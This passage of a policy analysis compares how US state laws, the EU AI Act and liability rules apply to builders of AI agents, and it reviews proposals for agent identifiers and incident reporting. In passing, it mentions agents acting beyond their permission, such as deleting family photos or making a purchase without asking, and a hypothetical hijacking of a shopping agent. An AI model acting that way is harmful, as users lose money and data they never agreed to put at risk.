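| Builder | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU AI Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Almost certainly a large frontier developer. Revenue is far above $500 million; exact training compute is not public | Model duties, very probably including those for systemic risk, plus system duties for its agents | Signed |
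| Salesforce | Apparently not covered. Ample revenue, but no known model above 10²⁶ operations | Transparency duties now; high-risk duties from December 2027 if it sells agents for uses such as recruitment | Did not sign |
| HubSpot | Apparently not covered, for the same reason | As for Salesforce. Its sales and support agents are mostly outside the high-risk uses | Did not sign |
| Perplexity | Apparently not covered. It adapts open-weight models, but nothing suggests training on this scale | Transparency duties. Model duties would depend on how much computing its adaptations used, which is unknown | Did not sign |
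| Manus | Apparently not covered. It has used Claude and adapted versions of Qwen | As for Perplexity; the computing used to adapt Qwen is unknown | Did not sign. Its former owner, Meta, did |
| OpenClaw | Not covered. The foundation trains no frontier model | Largely exempt as free open-source software, except for prohibited and high-risk uses and some transparency duties | Did not sign, although OpenAI, a donor, did |
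| Cursor before the sale | Unclear. Training compute and 2025 revenue are not public | Transparency duties, and probably model duties for its Composer models | The sale came first |
| Cursor after the sale | Its owner, SpaceX, is almost certainly a large frontier developer because of Grok | SpaceX provides both the Grok models and the agent | SpaceX is a party |

Cursor before its sale is the hardest case to classify. It said that more than 85% of Composer 2.5 was its own work and that the rest came from Moonshot's open-weight model. If it meant 85% of the computing, Cursor used about 5.7 times as much as Moonshot, well above the EU's one-third threshold. The American threshold is a fixed amount, so the ratio alone doesn't show whether Cursor met it. At exactly 85%, Cursor's own share would exceed 10²⁶ operations only if Moonshot had used more than about 1.8 × 10²⁵ to train the original model.

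Cursor had also been training Grok 4.5 with its buyer before the purchase closed. New York's definition of a person includes a group acting in concert, so such a joint project might make both partners frontier developers. The amended law was not yet in force in the summer of 2026, and no court has interpreted this definition.

Ownership matters less than the table may suggest, because both state laws count the revenue of affiliated companies but not their training compute. When Meta owned Manus, Meta's revenue counted toward Manus's total, but Meta's training of large models did not by itself make Manus a frontier developer. The purchase of Cursor also does not bring all of Grok Build under SB 53. SpaceX must publish a framework for its frontier models, but it does not have to report changes to which commands its coding agent can run without approval.

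### Why lawmakers chose the model

A compute threshold is convenient for companies because they know before training roughly how much computing they will use, while nobody can say in advance how dangerous the finished model will be. It also leaves the state with only a few companies to watch, since very few can afford to train on this scale. California's legislators also wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

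California's legislators acknowledged that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks later and that new laws might then be needed. The state's technology department must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered. Verification will be difficult while the labs keep their training figures private.

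The drawback is that a regulator can learn little about an agent's permissions from the size of its model. SB 53 excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. That exclusion alone would put the theft of customer data through Drift outside the law, because the theft did not involve the model. The law also would not cover Comet's failure to ask before a purchase or OpenClaw's unprotected default settings, because Perplexity and the OpenClaw maintainers made those choices in the scaffolding.

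Small builders have a reasonable case against being held to the same rules as the large labs. They build on models that the labs have already tested for the worst dangers, and asking each of them to repeat a bioweapons test would waste money. Suppose that testing and documenting an agent costs $300,000 a year. A startup with $2 million in revenue would spend 15% of it, while OpenAI would spend 0.003% of one quarter's revenue. Applying the same rule to everyone could therefore reduce the number of small builders and make the market more concentrated.

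This defence works better for catastrophic risks than for everyday ones. A startup can rely on Anthropic's work on whether Claude would help someone make a weapon, but Anthropic can't know that the startup has given its agent permission to issue refunds. The defence also doesn't justify exempting Salesforce, which can afford to test Agentforce. A fairer exemption would depend on what an agent can do. Any company whose agent moves customers' money would have to test it, but a two-person company whose agent summarises news could have almost no duties. The EU has taken a step in this direction by giving smaller companies simpler paperwork and lower penalties while keeping most of the substantive requirements.

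### Liability after an agent does harm

Liability law applies to builders regardless of their computing budget. Nannini and colleagues include the EU's revised Product Liability Directive among the laws that agent providers must follow. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, so the provider of a faulty model could be too.

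The directive doesn't let a company use a contract to limit its liability to the injured person, so it is much stronger than HubSpot's terms with its customers, but it covers only certain losses. Someone whose family photos were deleted by an agent could claim for the destroyed data. The directive leaves out purely financial losses, such as those of the traveller whose agent booked a hotel in the wrong Naples. A business that had to honour 500 mistaken refunds would also have to rely on its contract.

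The directive exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The OpenClaw Foundation would probably be exempt, although its paid staff and corporate donors could support an argument that its work is commercial. Microsoft, which sells an agent containing OpenClaw's code, would be responsible for defects in its own product, including any that come from that code. This division seems sensible, since Microsoft earns money from the product and can pay to have the code checked.

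In the United States, liability varies by state. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else caused it, so the law does not decide which company should pay.

Courts elsewhere have started to divide responsibility between the companies that deploy AI and those that supply it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada, the deployer, compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In the same year, a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers. The judge accepted that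 Workday could be acting on the employers' behalf, so suppliers may also have to answer for the results of their software.

Deployers will also have duties under the AI Act. From December 2027, a business that uses a high-risk agent must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. If a business turns an ordinary sales agent into one that rejects job applicants, it can take on the provider's duties too. A hobbyist who uses OpenClaw for personal errands has none of these duties.

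The main weakness of liability is that it depends on someone noticing the harm, tracing it to an agent and having enough money at stake to sue. A startup may also go bankrupt before it pays. Requiring insurance for agents that handle payments would help compensate victims when a startup goes bankrupt, and better records would make it easier to trace harm to an agent.

### Proposals aimed at the agent itself

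Several proposals would deal with permissions and deployment directly. They place the work on different parties.

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | Agent builders, who would attach them, and websites, which would have to check them | Mostly voluntary |
| Incident reporting for agents | Builders and deployers | State laws cover only frontier developers; EU reporting for high-risk systems starts with the other high-risk duties |
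| Required agent documentation | Builders | Part of the EU's rules for high-risk systems; otherwise voluntary |
| US standards for agents | Nobody directly, unless a law or contract refers to them | In development |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Mainly organisations that deploy agents, and their suppliers through contracts | Voluntary |

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed combining agent identifiers with monitoring and activity logs so that investigators could trace a harmful action to the people responsible. ChatGPT Agent already sends signed requests, which are one form of identifier. A law requiring identifiers would be easier to enforce against Perplexity than against a fraudster running an altered copy of OpenClaw. But if most legitimate agents identified themselves, a bank could be more suspicious of automated visitors that didn't.

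Incident reporting would probably give regulators the most new information for the money. Suppose attackers hijack a shopping agent and spend $400 from each of 300 accounts. The loss is $120,000, or about 0.01% of the $1 billion in SB 53's definition, so the builder would have no duty to report it to California. A national office that received such reports could warn other builders about the attack within days. The reporting threshold should be low for agents that can spend money or read private messages, but a duty to report every failed task would overwhelm the office with paperwork.

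Requiring documentation would help before anything goes wrong. Nannini and colleagues recommend that a provider begin by listing everything its agent can do, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. A small company could write this list in a few days, and its customers could use it to decide which approval steps to leave switched on. Nannini and colleagues also argue that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways the provider can't trace.

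NIST, the US standards agency, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 that covers security and agent identity, among other subjects. Its standards are voluntary, but customers can require them. HubSpot already cites a NIST risk framework for Breeze, and a government department could refuse to buy agents that don't meet a future NIST standard. Salesforce, which sells to such customers, would probably comply quickly, while a free project with no sales contracts would have much less reason to.

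Singapore's framework is the only one of these written specifically for organisations that use agents. It tells them to limit an agent's access and powers before deployment, keep named people accountable, and train the staff who work with it. SB 53 does not cover these choices. The framework has no penalties of its own, but a court deciding whether a business had been careless could use it as evidence of what a sensible deployer would have done.

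### Whether Washington has displaced the state laws

Federal action does not appear to have displaced either state law by early December 2026. SB 53 remains in force, and the amended RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The Trump administration has tried to weaken such laws since December 2025, when Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge them and to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order can't overturn a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to do it. The Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on high-risk AI, according to Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit entre Washington et les États* (2026).

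Congress has considered replacing the state laws. *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a June draft by a House Republican and a House Democrat that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI. In exchange, large frontier developers would have to let licensed auditors check them every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft's requirements are stricter than those of SB 53, which requires no audits. Clubic reports that 36 state attorneys general opposed any broad federal override. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators were negotiating their own version in September, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

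Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new majority's plans for AI are still unclear and that the states may move faster. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so federal law could reduce the duties it imposes without the state repealing anything.

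The House draft's main duties would also not apply to most agent builders, because they cover companies with more than $500 million in revenue that have trained the most powerful models. States would keep the power to regulate how people use AI, which could include rules for deployers. For agents, the line between developing AI and using it is unclear. When HubSpot decides that an agent may change customer records without approval, it is developing a product, but it is also using a model that OpenAI developed. A state that required approval for such changes might have to defend its rule in court before enforcing it.
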